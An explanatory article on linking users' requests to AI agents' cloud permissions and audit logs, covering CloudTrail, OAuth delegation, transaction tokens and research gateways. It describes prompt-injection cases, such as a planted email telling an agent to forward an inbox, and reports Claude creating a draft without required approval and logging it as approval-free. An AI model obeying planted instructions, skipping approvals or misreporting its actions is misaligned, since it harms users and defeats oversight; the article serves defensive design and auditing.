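# Intent-linked audit trails for AI agents' cloud access: recording why permissions were granted and flagging unusual requests

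## How AI agents get cloud access and what ordinary logs record

An intent-linked audit trail connects what somebody asked an AI agent to do with the permissions the agent obtained, the credentials that carried those permissions, and the data the agent then accessed. Cloud providers can already log the later parts of that sequence in detail. The original request is usually recorded in another system or not at all. Ways of linking it to the cloud logs range from features a company can turn on today to standards still in draft.

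A cloud account is a company's rented share of a provider's storage, databases and computing power. Everything in it responds to API calls, short structured messages that each tell a service to do one thing, such as list the files in a folder or start a server. Employees send these calls by clicking in a web console or typing commands, ordinary programs send them on a schedule, and agents now send them too. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, defines an agent as software that uses a language model to interact with outside resources and that, unlike a chatbot, can take actions based on decisions the model makes as it runs.

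Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs a server through which AI agents can call more than 15,000 API operations, according to AWS. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting language models to tools. InfoQ's *AWS MCP Server Reaches GA with Full API Coverage and IAM-Based Governance* (2026) reported that the server left preview in May 2026.

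### Roles, permissions and tokens

A permission names an action and the things it applies to. On AWS, `s3:ListBucket` lets its holder list the names, sizes and dates of files in a storage bucket (a named container), but not read their contents. Reading the contents requires `s3:GetObject`.

A role is an identity that carries a set of permissions and belongs to no particular person. People and programs take on a role temporarily, and while they hold it they can do whatever its permissions allow.

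A caller has to show that it has permission before a service will act on its call. Much of the vocabulary for this comes from OAuth, a standard that lets one application use another on a person's behalf without learning the person's password. The authorization server decides on access requests and issues tokens. If it approves a request, it creates a grant, which is a permission with a scope (the actions and resources it covers) and an expiry time. The caller shows that it has the grant by sending the service an access token, a short-lived credential.

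Two AWS services issue credentials that agents can use. The Security Token Service issues temporary credentials to callers that are allowed to assume a role. It predates agents and does not use OAuth, but its credentials serve the same purpose as an access token. AWS Sign-In, the newer option for agents, acts as an OAuth authorization server for the AWS MCP Server, which began accepting OAuth on 9 July 2026, according to Classmethod's *Trying Out the New "OAuth Authentication" Feature of the AWS MCP Server* (2026).

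### One access, step by step

Suppose a finance analyst asks an agent why storage spending rose in October. The agent first asks to read billing data, as expected, and then a bucket of customer database backups.

If the company built the agent itself, its engineers can have the agent request separate, narrowed credentials for each job, as AWS recommends. The second access would then run like this:

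1. The agent's program sends the Security Token Service a request to take on a role. The request names the role, gives the session a label, and can attach a session policy, which is a list of permissions for this session only.
2. The token service checks whether this caller may take on that role. If the company's policies forbid it, the sequence stops here.
3. The token service returns temporary credentials, which last an hour in AWS's sample code. They allow only what the role's own policies and the session policy both allow, so a session policy can shrink a role's powers and never enlarge them.
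4. The agent asks for a file from the bucket. If the call goes through the AWS MCP Server, that server attaches a marker showing where the call came from and forwards it to the storage service, which checks the permissions and returns the file.
5. CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, writes an entry for the credential request. If the company has switched on the right category of logging, it writes another for the file.

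The OAuth route has fewer decision points. The agent requests authorization, AWS Sign-In authenticates the analyst, and the agent receives tokens that let it act for the analyst. AWS points out that this gives the agent no additional permissions, which limits what it can do. But if the analyst's role can already open the backups, the agent can open them too, without making the second request in the story, so there is no decision about the backup bucket to log.

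### What one entry contains

AWS has published a sample CloudTrail entry for an agent reading a stored file through AWS's MCP server. The sample is shortened, so the time and resource in the table come from AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*.

| What a reader wants to know | Field | What it holds for an agent's file read |
|---|---|---|
| Who called | `userIdentity` | The role `DeveloperRole`, the session label `developer-session`, and the name of the MCP server that passed on the call |
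| Which action | `eventName` | `GetObject` |
| Which service | `eventSource` | `s3.amazonaws.com` |
| Which resource | `resources` | Identifiers of the resources accessed, where the service supplies them |
| When | `eventTime` | The date and time the request was completed, in universal time |
| From which address | `sourceIPAddress` | `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` |

For the agent, the address field in the last row holds the name of Amazon's own server. This is less useful than the network address it would hold for a person at a laptop, which an investigator could follow up.

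The larger omission is the purpose of the access. A CloudTrail record has about thirty possible top-level fields, and none is for why the caller needed the data. The `reason` field explains only why a log record arrived late or needed correcting. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* similarly describes its logs as a way to answer "who did what, where, and when?" Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* mentions an option to attach custom information to storage logs, but a company has to choose to use it and decide what to include.

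AWS comes somewhat closer with a separate entry for each tool call an agent makes through the MCP server. AWS's sample entry includes an exact copy of the parameters the agent sent, which show what the agent told the server to do. But the analyst's question about October went to the agent, and it won't be among the parameters unless the agent's builders pass it along.

In the storage example, the agent could have read the backups for any of three reasons, and each would produce the same `GetObject` entry. It may have been diligent, since the backups might well be what grew, and a conscientious human could have looked at them too. It may have overreached, since listing the file sizes would have answered the analyst's question without opening any customer records, and the permission to list is separate from the permission to read. Or somebody may have planted an instruction in a document the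 agent had processed, an attack called prompt injection.

CloudTrail would not make such an entry on its default settings. It classes reading a stored file as a "data event", and according to AWS's *Logging data events*, it does not log these unless the customer turns them on and pays extra. AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* confirms that CloudTrail records the creation or deletion of a bucket by default, but not requests for the files inside it. CloudTrail also records requests for temporary credentials by default. So a company using the defaults could see in CloudTrail that its agent obtained credentials, but not which backups it opened.

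According to AWS's security guidance, the calls that its MCP server passes on to other services count as data events, which CloudTrail logs only if customers enable them. AWS's launch announcement for the server is easy to misread on this point because it says CloudTrail captures all API calls "for a complete record". Google also turns data access logs off by default for every service except BigQuery, its data-analysis service, according to Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs*.

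### Why agents widen the gap

Cloud logs did not record the purpose of an access even before there were agents, but people could usually find the reason elsewhere. If an employee opened a strange file, a manager could ask about it, and if a program opened it, an engineer could find the responsible line in the source code.

According to AWS, a developer can identify every API call a traditional application will make by reviewing its code, but an agent's code shows only which tools are available, and the model picks among them at run time. An investigator can ask the agent afterwards why it made a call, but the answer is newly generated text, and it is hard to know how far to trust it.

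Agents also receive looser instructions. South contrasts them with ordinary software, where a button click or a submitted form is a "clear, auditable grant of intent". An agent might get a scanned invoice and a voice message, and have to work out what the user wants and how much authority they are granting. It could act on the question "Why did storage spending rose in October?" despite the grammatical error, although the question names no bucket, file or permission. AWS's guidance describes a hypothetical failure close to the running example, in which an agent analysing storage costs wrongly concludes that busy production data is unused and deletes it to save money. The agent could have had permission to make every call involved.

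Agents also tend to run under identities that belong to someone or something else. AWS warns that developers who set up a coding assistant often give it their own administrator credentials or a role that a whole team shares. Those roles have broad permissions because a human was expected to use them with judgment. They also make it harder to tell from the log who acted. Once a user has taken on a role, the default identity in later entries is, in the words of AWS's documentation, "Role identity only (no user)". AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* describes an optional field for the original user's identity, but an administrator has to configure it first.

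Logs sometimes attribute an agent's actions to the user. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* describes this happening when an agent acts with the user's token. Auth0 sells a product for this problem, but South's whitepaper for a standards body gives the same account. Identity specialists call this impersonation, as opposed to delegation, where both identities stay visible. The MCP server's marker helps to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's only when the agent uses that server. Many coding agents can also run shell commands, and AWS acknowledges that calls sent that way use the developer's credentials and carry no marker.

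An agent can also make thousands of calls in seconds, by AWS's estimate, and the calls for a single request may go to several companies' systems. In one of Auth0's examples, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email to a customer. The agent retrieves stored tokens, reads a document in Google Drive and looks up the customer in Salesforce, which leaves evidence of the request in at least three places.

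AWS cautions that even its own CloudTrail files list entries in no specific order. Each event has its own identifier, but no standard field marks the calls that belong to one task. For agents that use OAuth, AWS adds an identifier for the sign-in session, so an investigator can gather the calls that followed from one sign-in. However, an analyst might ask the agent ten questions in that session, and any of them could have led it to read the customer backups.

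## What "intent" means in an access record

A company could try to fill this gap by adding an "intent" field to its records, but people use that word for at least five different things. They have different authors, and some deserve much more trust than others. In the storage example they might look like this:

| Meaning | Who writes it, and when | In the storage example | What software can check |
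|---|---|---|---|
| User request | The person or system that starts the task, before the agent acts | "Why did storage spending rise in October?" | That this user sent the text and nobody altered it |
| Registered purpose | The organization, when it sets the agent up | Cost reporting for the finance team | That the agent's permissions stay within a list kept for that purpose |
| Approved plan | The agent or another program drafts it, and a person accepts it before the steps it covers | Read billing data, list the sizes of backup files, open none of them | That each call falls within the plan |
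| Stated reason | The agent, when it asks for a permission | "I need to open the backups to see what grew" | That a reason is present and mentions a real task |
| Inferred purpose | A monitor, during or after the task | Possible bulk copying of customer data | How often the monitor is right on cases with known answers |

The separate statements of intent in an access record are most useful to an investigator when they disagree. If an analyst approved a plan to open no files and the agent then gave a reason for opening them, someone should investigate. A single field that stored only the latest statement would hide the conflict.

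The user request is the easiest to authenticate. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and the company's tools. The gateway stores a hash of the request, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. It accepts only messages from the authenticated user as requests, and excludes attachments, web pages and the agent's own earlier replies because an attacker could have planted instructions in them. A matching hash proves that the analyst typed these words, but not what she meant by them.

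Zhu and Wang use their own terms for intent, which can cause confusion. "Expressed intent" is the user's request. "Inferred intent" is a classifier's reading of that request and does not involve monitoring behaviour. "Authorized intent" is the part of that reading that the company's policy permits.

An approved plan is the easiest to enforce because it can name specific actions and resources. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, says that a click in the agent's own window does not count as authorization by itself. The agent has to tie the click to a grant from the authorization server. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds that the system should clearly show the person the plan's limits and record the version they approved.

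Recording a stated reason doesn't show that it is true. An inferred purpose is the monitor's guess, and a company that has measured the monitor's overall accuracy may still be unable to confirm the guess about a particular access.

### Purposes registered in advance

Access control based on registered purposes is much older than AI agents. In *Hippocratic Databases* (2002), Rakesh Agrawal and three colleagues at IBM proposed a database that would store personal data along with the purposes for which a company had collected it. For each purpose, the database would list which columns queries could read and which users could run them. Every query would come with a declared purpose, and the database would not return home addresses, for example, if that purpose did not cover them.

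A dishonest caller can get around this by declaring a purpose that does cover addresses. Agrawal and his colleagues anticipated part of this problem and suggested comparing each query with the usual pattern for that purpose and that user.

*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), by Michael Tschantz, Anupam Datta and Jeannette Wing, defines an action as being for a purpose if the person took it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. The paper models planning as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new states with certain probabilities and earns a reward. An auditor sets the reward to measure progress towards the permitted purpose, works out the best plans, and compares them with the logged actions. If the actions fit none of the best plans, the person was not simply pursuing the permitted purpose. If they do fit, the auditor learns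 much less, because the same actions might also fit a forbidden purpose.

The method assumes that whoever acted planned well, which is doubtful for agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 language-model agents on 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a tool with more privileges than they needed in over 30% of cases. The auditor's calculation would flag an agent that opens the backups when a list of file sizes would have been enough, even though the agent may simply have planned badly.

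A registered purpose is also too broad to explain a particular access. "Cost reporting" can show that the agent had no legitimate reason to access the payroll system, but it applies equally to all ten of the analyst's questions, so it can't show which one led the agent to access the backups.

### Three hard cases

**One call can serve both the user's purpose and an attacker's.** *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list tells the agent to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack. The agent makes one call to read the latest 20 emails, one of which contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The agent could use the emails from that call for both the summary and the theft.

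No single value in a purpose field would correctly describe the inbox read. The user's task justified the read, and the two purposes become distinguishable only at a later call, when the agent tries to send the inbox's contents out. A record therefore has to link purposes to sequences of calls and allow one call to belong to more than one sequence. Access controls also need to treat reading and sending separately. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to access a document need not include permission to transmit it.

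The instruction may be vague. A user who types "clean up my folders" might want the agent to sort files into subfolders, remove duplicates or delete everything older than a year. Software can prove that the user typed those words, but the words don't indicate which plan the user meant, and the plans need quite different permissions.

Some program or person has to decide what a user's request permits. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent delete files only from the temporary folder, with the written rationale that it should "only remove temporary files when organizing". The rule is sensible, but the user never said that tidying meant deleting only temporary files.

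Zhu and Wang would have the gateway ask the user to clarify, or give the agent only minimal tools in the meantime. They would also split up a request such as "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve", giving the agent permission to read first and permission to delete only after the user has picked a record. If the folder-cleaning agent worked this way, an investigator could trace each deletion to a list the user had seen, which would be much stronger evidence than the original instruction that the user wanted a particular file gone.

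**The task may change midway for good reasons.** When the user asks for Alice's to-do list, nobody can know from the request alone that the job will involve Slack. The rules in Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, come from the request and a limited set of trusted information, so it has trouble predicting the permissions for tasks like this. Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, lets the rules change as the agent works:

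1. A language model reads the request and writes rules that allow one action, searching for Alice's email.
2. The agent reads the to-do list, and the model proposes new rules that also allow reading other emails and posting to Slack.
3. A solver, a program that settles logical questions mechanically, compares the new rules with the old ones. These allow more, so they count as an expansion and need approval.
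4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes limiting posts to that name. The solver finds that this only removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.

If the planted instruction causes the model to propose a rule for sending email, the solver will classify that rule as an expansion too. It can't distinguish Alice's legitimate list from the attacker's instruction, since both arrived in emails and both require more access. It guarantees that the agent's permissions won't grow unless an approver accepts the change. A company can have a person review changes, or have the system accept or refuse them all automatically. With automatic acceptance, the guarantee provides very little protection.

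Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that settles a choice within a grant from information that would enlarge the grant. If the user has permitted the agent to send a report to the partner's contact, the agent can use a trusted directory to identify that contact as Alice. An instruction in a retrieved document to copy in Bob would add a new recipient, and the document has no authority to do that. A record of a changed plan should therefore include each version of the plan, the information that prompted the change, and who had the authority to accept it.

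### From a request to a list of permissions

No agreed method exists for turning a request into permissions. Kasselman and colleagues, whose employers include AWS, Okta and OpenAI, call the task a "mission" and expect it to be translated into permissions in a planning step before the agent requests authorization, but they treat the translation process as out of scope. In the July 2026 version of their working draft, which expires in January 2027, the minimum audit record includes the agent, the user, the resource, the action, the decision and a correlation identifier, but not the mission or a reason for the access.

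Zhu and Wang have built a prototype of the missing step. It produces an "intent certificate", a short-lived record of what the gateway takes the request to permit. For the storage question, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The gateway takes the analyst's authenticated message and sets all other text aside.
2. A classifier, which can be a set of rules or a language model, assigns types of action to the request. Here they would be reading and summarizing.
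3. The classifier extracts limits, such as which records and which dates.
4. The gateway hides tools that the request doesn't call for, such as those for exporting or deleting. It can only take permissions away, so the agent never gets more than the company's standing policy allows.
5. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway compares the tool, the parameters and the likely effect with the certificate.

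Most of the risk is in step 3. If the classifier writes the limit as "October billing data", the gateway will block the agent from opening the backups. If it writes "storage data", the gateway will let the agent open them, even though every later check works correctly.

On 176 synthetic tasks, a rule-based classifier chose the right types of action 68% of the time and the right resource limits 90% of the time. A hybrid version scored 86% and 99%. Zhu and Wang were testing their own design, wrote both the tasks and the correct answers, and list a company, Accentrust, alongside their universities. In trials with real language models, the agents completed no unsafe actions, but the gateway accepted drafts that went beyond the user's request in 9% to 27% of the attack and mismatch tasks. A draft has no effect until somebody approves it, but it puts an unjustified request in front of a reviewer.

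MiniScope, another research system, treats the translation as an optimization problem. It uses an integer program, a method for finding the combination of whole items with the lowest total weight, to select the smallest set of permissions sufficient for the task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether there is only one such set. If there are several, the weights someone assigned to the permissions determine which one the agent receives.

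Zhou and Zhang have a more basic objection to minimizing the permissions for a plan that the agent has already chosen. A plan that opens the backups really does need permission to read customer records, and no optimizer can remove it. They would have the system look for a better plan first. It should search among the plans that are good enough for the goal, and choose a plan π for which

A(π) ⊆ G

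where A(π) is the set of permissions that the plan needs and G is the set available under the current grant. If no plan qualifies, the agent can ask for more access, offer a reduced result or seek clarification. The backup-opening plan would then have to compete with one that only lists file sizes. The two authors concede that some comparisons have no clear winner, as when one plan needs sensitive local files and another sends data to an outside service.

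Even a good list of permissions can lose its meaning when a system converts it into a credential. Suppose a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, and the system issues a token with a general permission to send mail. The mail service can validate the token perfectly and still deliver the summary to Bob. Zhou and Zhang state the requirement as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and E gives the effects they allow. α expresses those effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. The token fails the test because it allows delivery to Bob, which is not in ⟦P⟧.

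Some requests don't fit into ordinary scopes. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase". The amount depends on a balance the agent hasn't looked up yet, so nobody can write it into a fixed scope beforehand.

### What the surveyed systems do

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 systems that let permissions vary by user. They covered eight peer-reviewed publications, 12 preprints and one open-source project, and finished the review in early June 2026. Their classification shows how each system arrives at the rules it works with:

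| Source of the internal rules | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| The user's own rules or choices, used as they are | 9 |
| An AI model's prediction from the request or other context | 7 |
| An AI model's translation of a policy the user has specified | 4 |
| A fixed procedure applied to the user's policy | 2 |
| No translation | 1 |

The numbers add up to 23 because one system, AC4A, offers three of these methods. At most seven systems start from anything like the user request, and the others mainly start from settings or policies that the user supplies separately. The survey counts Progent among the nine that use the user's own rules because it cites Progent's August 2025 version. In the newer version described above, a language model writes the rules.

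Twelve of the systems enforce their rules with ordinary code, which always gives the same answer for the same call and rules. Most of the others have a language model judge the calls or write the code that checks them. Three of the twelve also ask the user to decide on some actions as they come up. Michael and Roesner found no system that combined formally defined rules, predictable enforcement and little work for the user.

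Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 tasks involving files and email. It completed an average of 14.0 with no restrictions, 12.0 under Conseca, 12.2 under a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none under a fixed policy that banned every change to files or email. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security problems. The unrestricted agent forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task but one. In that task, the user had asked the agent to perform whatever tasks it found in urgent emails, which authorized the agent to follow instructions from whoever wrote them. The prototype was small and ran Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old.

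Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two public collections of attacks against agents. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, 70.3% succeeded without it and 3.9% with it. Only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, which suggests that users wouldn't be flooded with questions. None of these figures measures how often the rules matched what the user had wanted.

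In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring that. They asked 205 participants which data an assistant could share in various situations, and built a model to predict the answers. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 66.9% for users whose earlier choices it had not seen. The study covered personal data, not cloud accounts. Even a correct prediction shows only what the user would have allowed, and people often allow more than a task needs.

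Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents, and one result shows how easily software can confuse these meanings of intent. They set Anthropic's Claude chatbot to require approval before creating an email draft, but it created one without asking and marked the logged call as needing no approval. When they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt, meaning it had treated a user request as an approved plan. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic.

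### Whether permissions can capture intent

Advocates of intent-based access control argue that permissions describe what an agent may do but not why. Zhu and Wang describe an agent permitted to read and export records because the company needs both for different jobs. If a user asks for a summary and the agent exports the records, an ordinary permission check will allow it. Tsai and Bagdasarian, of Google, similarly argue that whether deleting an email is appropriate depends on what the user is trying to achieve. *Beyond OAuth* goes further and proposes that the text of a specific task should itself be the authorization, with no separate permissions for the user to grant.

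*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) takes the opposing view that intent is too loose to enforce until someone turns it into explicit permissions. It argues that plain-language prompts are an incomplete security tool because users give poor instructions, attackers inject their own, and auditors have trouble checking the result. It recommends converting these prompts into structured permissions that software can read and people can audit.

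Michael and Roesner raise a different objection, about whose intent should count. A customer service agent deals with many people who want different things, and some of them may be trying to misuse it. The same is true inside a company. An analyst who plans to steal customer records can type a sincere request for them, and a system that translated her intent without error would help her steal them. Her request can narrow the access the company allows, as in Zhu and Wang's design, but it shouldn't be able to expand that access.

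The two sides are more alike in enforcement than their descriptions suggest. Zhu and Wang's certificate is a set of permissions for one task, listing types of action, resources and limits. Conseca's policies are rules about commands and their parameters. Both systems check each call the agent makes against a list, without examining a purpose. The method in *Beyond OAuth* also has to divide the task text into parts that software can check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that this division can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may produce a part that is broader than the user intended.

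So the second camp seems to be right about what software can enforce, but a company still has reason to keep the original request after deriving permissions from it. If a classifier treats a question about storage spending as permission to open the backups, every later check will approve the access. Only someone who can compare the analyst's words with the resulting permissions will be able to see the mistake.

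## How tokens and cloud logs identify the user and the agent

Keeping the analyst's question helps an investigator only if later records identify both the agent that opened the backups and the analyst it was working for. An OAuth standard describes how to put both identities in one token, but a cloud log has its own fields for callers and can easily record only one identity.

### Delegation and impersonation

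The usual definitions of impersonation and delegation come from *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, which the IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693. With impersonation, a service can identify only the user, while with delegation it can also identify the agent.

An authorization server can limit an impersonating agent to a few actions, a few minutes or a single use. Even then, the log makes it look as if the analyst opened the backups herself, which is why South argues for replacing impersonation with delegation.

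Token exchange means trading one token for another. For delegation, it works like this:

1. The agent sends the authorization server the analyst's token, as the `subject_token`, and a token for itself, as the `actor_token`.
2. The server checks both. The analyst's token can include a `may_act` claim, which names a party allowed to act for her, and the server can use it to decide whether this agent qualifies.
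3. The server issues a new token that identifies both of them.

The last step is optional because the standard lets the authorization server's policy determine whether the new token shows both identities. In the standard's impersonation example, the request has no actor token and the resulting token identifies only the user. A company can therefore use token exchange everywhere and still have agents that do not appear in its logs.

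Here is what a delegated token might contain in the storage example, once decoded:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://storage.example.com",
  "exp": 1791370800,
  "scope": "backups.list",
  "sub": "analyst@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "cost-agent"
  }
}
```

This is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a list of statements, called claims, that the issuer signs so that a recipient can detect any change to them. The claims at the top give the token's issuer, intended service, expiry time and scope. The `sub` (subject) claim identifies the analyst, and `act` (actor) identifies the agent working for her.

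Suppose the cost agent now passes the job to a second agent that specializes in storage. The storage agent's token could record both:

```json
{
  "sub": "analyst@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "storage-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "cost-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the agent making the call, and each `act` nested inside it identifies an agent that acted earlier. The analyst remains the subject however many agents join the chain. Ping Identity's *Identifying Agents with Token Exchange* (2026) documents the same nesting in Ping's identity products, so companies can already buy software that supports it.

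### What a service may do with earlier actors

A service that receives the nested token may record the cost agent's name but must not use it to decide on access. Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only", and a service that follows the standard uses only the current actor and the top-level claims to make that decision.

Under that rule, if an outside agent that the company distrusts passes a task to the storage agent, which the company trusts, the storage service must not refuse the call because of where the task came from. The company would have to stop it earlier, when the authorization server decides whether to issue the token.

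The nested list can also be an unreliable history. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the chain. One authorization server might keep every earlier actor while another drops some. Some implementations also list an agent twice if it exchanges its token twice, for example to narrow the scope, so the number of entries may not match the number of agents.

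Three drafts from 2026, none of them a finished standard, propose fixes for parts of this problem. Prasad and colleagues propose six sets of rules. Under some, the receiving service gets the whole chain, while under others it gets only part of the chain or just the current actor. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors in different kinds of token, including whether an actor is a person or an agent. Its companion draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026), adds a signed receipt for each step, recording which issuer added which actor.

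A missing `act` claim is also ambiguous. The analyst may have made the call herself, or an agent may have been impersonating her. An agent that runs on a schedule, on no one's behalf, may also have a token without an `act` claim, but its subject would normally be the agent itself.

A token obtained through an exchange isn't closely tied to the original. If the company revokes the analyst's original token, the agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass on the revocation.

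### Naming exact actions and resources

Short labels such as `backups.list`, used in the `scope` claim in the examples above, are too coarse for some permissions. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), published by the IETF as RFC 9396, adds a more detailed alternative in which the application sends a list of structured entries called `authorization_details`. In the standard's payment example, the entry gives the amount, 123.50 euros, and the name and bank account of the merchant receiving it.

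Each entry must have a type, which determines what else it can contain. The standard also suggests common fields for actions, kinds of data, locations and the identifier of a specific resource. In the storage example, the agent might ask for:

```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "storage_access",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "datatypes": ["billing"]
  },
  {
    "type": "storage_access",
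    "actions": ["list"],
    "datatypes": ["backups"]
  }
]
```

Shortening this to a single entry with both actions and both kinds of data would increase the access requested. Under the combination rule in an IETF (2022) draft of the standard, every action in an entry applies to every kind of data in it, so the single entry would cover four permissions instead of two, including permission to read the backups.

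With this detail, the log of the grant can show an investigator exactly what the authorization server allowed, but the detail doesn't explain why the agent needed the access. None of the common fields records the purpose, although a company could add a field for it to a type it defines itself.

Defining types is also much of the work. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that the standard gives applications no way to look up what a type means, so they rely on agreements made in advance. This is especially inconvenient for an agent that chooses its tools while it works. Zehavi's draft would let the agent's software retrieve a type's description automatically and find out what to add if a request lacked necessary details.

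Another draft (Rosomakho, 2026) uses these entries to tie a token to a single operation. A client receives a challenge about the operation and takes it to the authorization server. The server obtains any approval it needs and issues a token that describes the approved operation. The client then presents the token as evidence that the server authorized the operation.

### Transaction tokens

A request to a company often passes through several internal programs. When it reaches a database, the database may be able to identify only the last program that called it. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a signed token that accompanies the request through each program and lasts minutes at most.

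A gateway at the edge of the company's systems receives the agent's ordinary access token. It sends that token to a transaction token service, which issues a new one for this transaction only. Each internal program checks the new token and passes it on unchanged. For the analyst's question, it might contain:

| Claim | What it is for | Possible value |
|---|---|---|
| `txn` | A unique identifier for the transaction | `97053963-771d` |
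| `sub` | The person or program the transaction is for | The analyst |
| `scope` | The purpose, as narrowly as the company can define it | `storage.cost.report` |
| `tctx` | Details that stay fixed throughout | October, billing data |
| `rctx` | The circumstances of the request | Her network address and how she signed in |
| `req_wl` | The internal program that asked for the token | The company's gateway |

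This comes closer to recording a reason than anything in the two finished standards. However, the purpose is a label from the company's vocabulary, so it is more like a registered purpose than the analyst's request. If she asked ten questions about costs, the tokens for all ten could have the same `scope`. Their `txn` values would differ, so the `txn` claim is more useful for matching each access to a question.

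The signature proves that the token service issued these claims, but not that they are true. The draft allows a program that has no incoming token to supply the user's identity in an unsigned message. It also covers scheduled jobs in which an internal program chooses a user to impersonate. The token service has to decide which programs to trust with this, and an investigator who finds the analyst's name in `sub` would need to know how it got there.

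A log shouldn't contain the complete token, because a thief could copy it and use it before it expired. Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow programs to log either a hash of the token, which can be matched to the token service's records, or the token's contents with the signature removed. The contents are easier to read than a hash, but nobody can later check them against the signature.

Transaction tokens are valid only within one trust domain, a group of systems under common security rules. If the company's systems form one domain and its rented storage is outside it, the chain of tokens would end before the final call to the backup bucket, which still needs ordinary cloud credentials.

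The proposal is further along than most drafts in this area. According to the IETF's status page for the draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues, the OAuth working group has reached consensus on the July 2026 version and plans to submit it for the next stage of approval in December 2026.

### Adding agents to transaction tokens

A basic transaction token doesn't distinguish agents from other programs. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extra claim, `agentic_ctx`, that identifies the agent that started the transaction and the one that most recently received a token. The claim also records how many agents the task has passed through. Raut has also drafted deployment guidance, *OAuth Transaction Tokens Best Current Practice* (2026), but neither document is a standard.

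The extension uses the `act` claim differently from RFC 8693, which could easily mislead someone reading logs from both. Suppose an outside assistant passes a task to the cost agent, which passes it to the storage agent:

| Question | Nested token under RFC 8693 | Raut's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the storage agent, which makes the call? | The outermost `act` | `proximate_agent` |
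| Where is the assistant, which started the task? | The innermost `act` | `act` and `originator` |
| Where is the cost agent, in the middle? | Between the other two | Only in the token service's log |
| Can the receiving service consider the assistant when it decides on access? | No | Yes |

In the draft, `act` always identifies the agent that obtained the original access token. A reader who assumed it identified the current agent would blame the assistant for the storage agent's actions.

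The last row deals with a distrusted agent working through a trusted one. The draft lets a company give each agent an assurance level, such as "low" or "high", and the token carries the lowest level in the chain. A task that begins with a low-assurance assistant keeps its low level even after a high-assurance agent takes it over, and the storage service can refuse it.

The May 2026 version of Raut's draft listed every agent in the token. The October version leaves out the middle agents, so an investigator has to identify them from the token service's log, which the draft recommends keeping but doesn't require. For each exchange, the log would include the transaction identifier, the agent, the time and the resulting agent count. The count will be wrong if an agent calls the next program without first requesting a replacement token.

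An agent can also include a session identifier so that its own team can find the matching run in the team's records. The agent's software supplies this value and nobody verifies it, so the draft prohibits using it for access decisions.

Raut also requires the surrounding software, not the language model, to obtain the tokens. The model must not see them or be able to skip the exchange. Otherwise, a planted instruction could lead it to skip the exchange, and the records would omit part of the chain.

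### AWS: roles, sessions and tags

CloudTrail identifies a caller mainly by its role and session, so companies using AWS have to use those to make agents distinguishable. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends a dedicated role for each type of agent, with a recognizable name such as `agent-role-cost-report`. It also recommends an organization-wide rule that stops agents from taking on roles meant for people.

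AWS treats separate identities and separate permissions as different goals. An agent with a dedicated role and an administrator's permissions would be easy to find in the log, but it could still delete the production database.

The role identifies the agent but not the analyst. AWS offers several places to put more information, and they are not equally useful.

The agent's program chooses a label called the session name, which CloudTrail shows in later entries for that session. The name could include the analyst's staff number or task number, and AWS suggests including the parent agent's identifier when one agent takes on another's role. These details are accurate only if the program enters them correctly.

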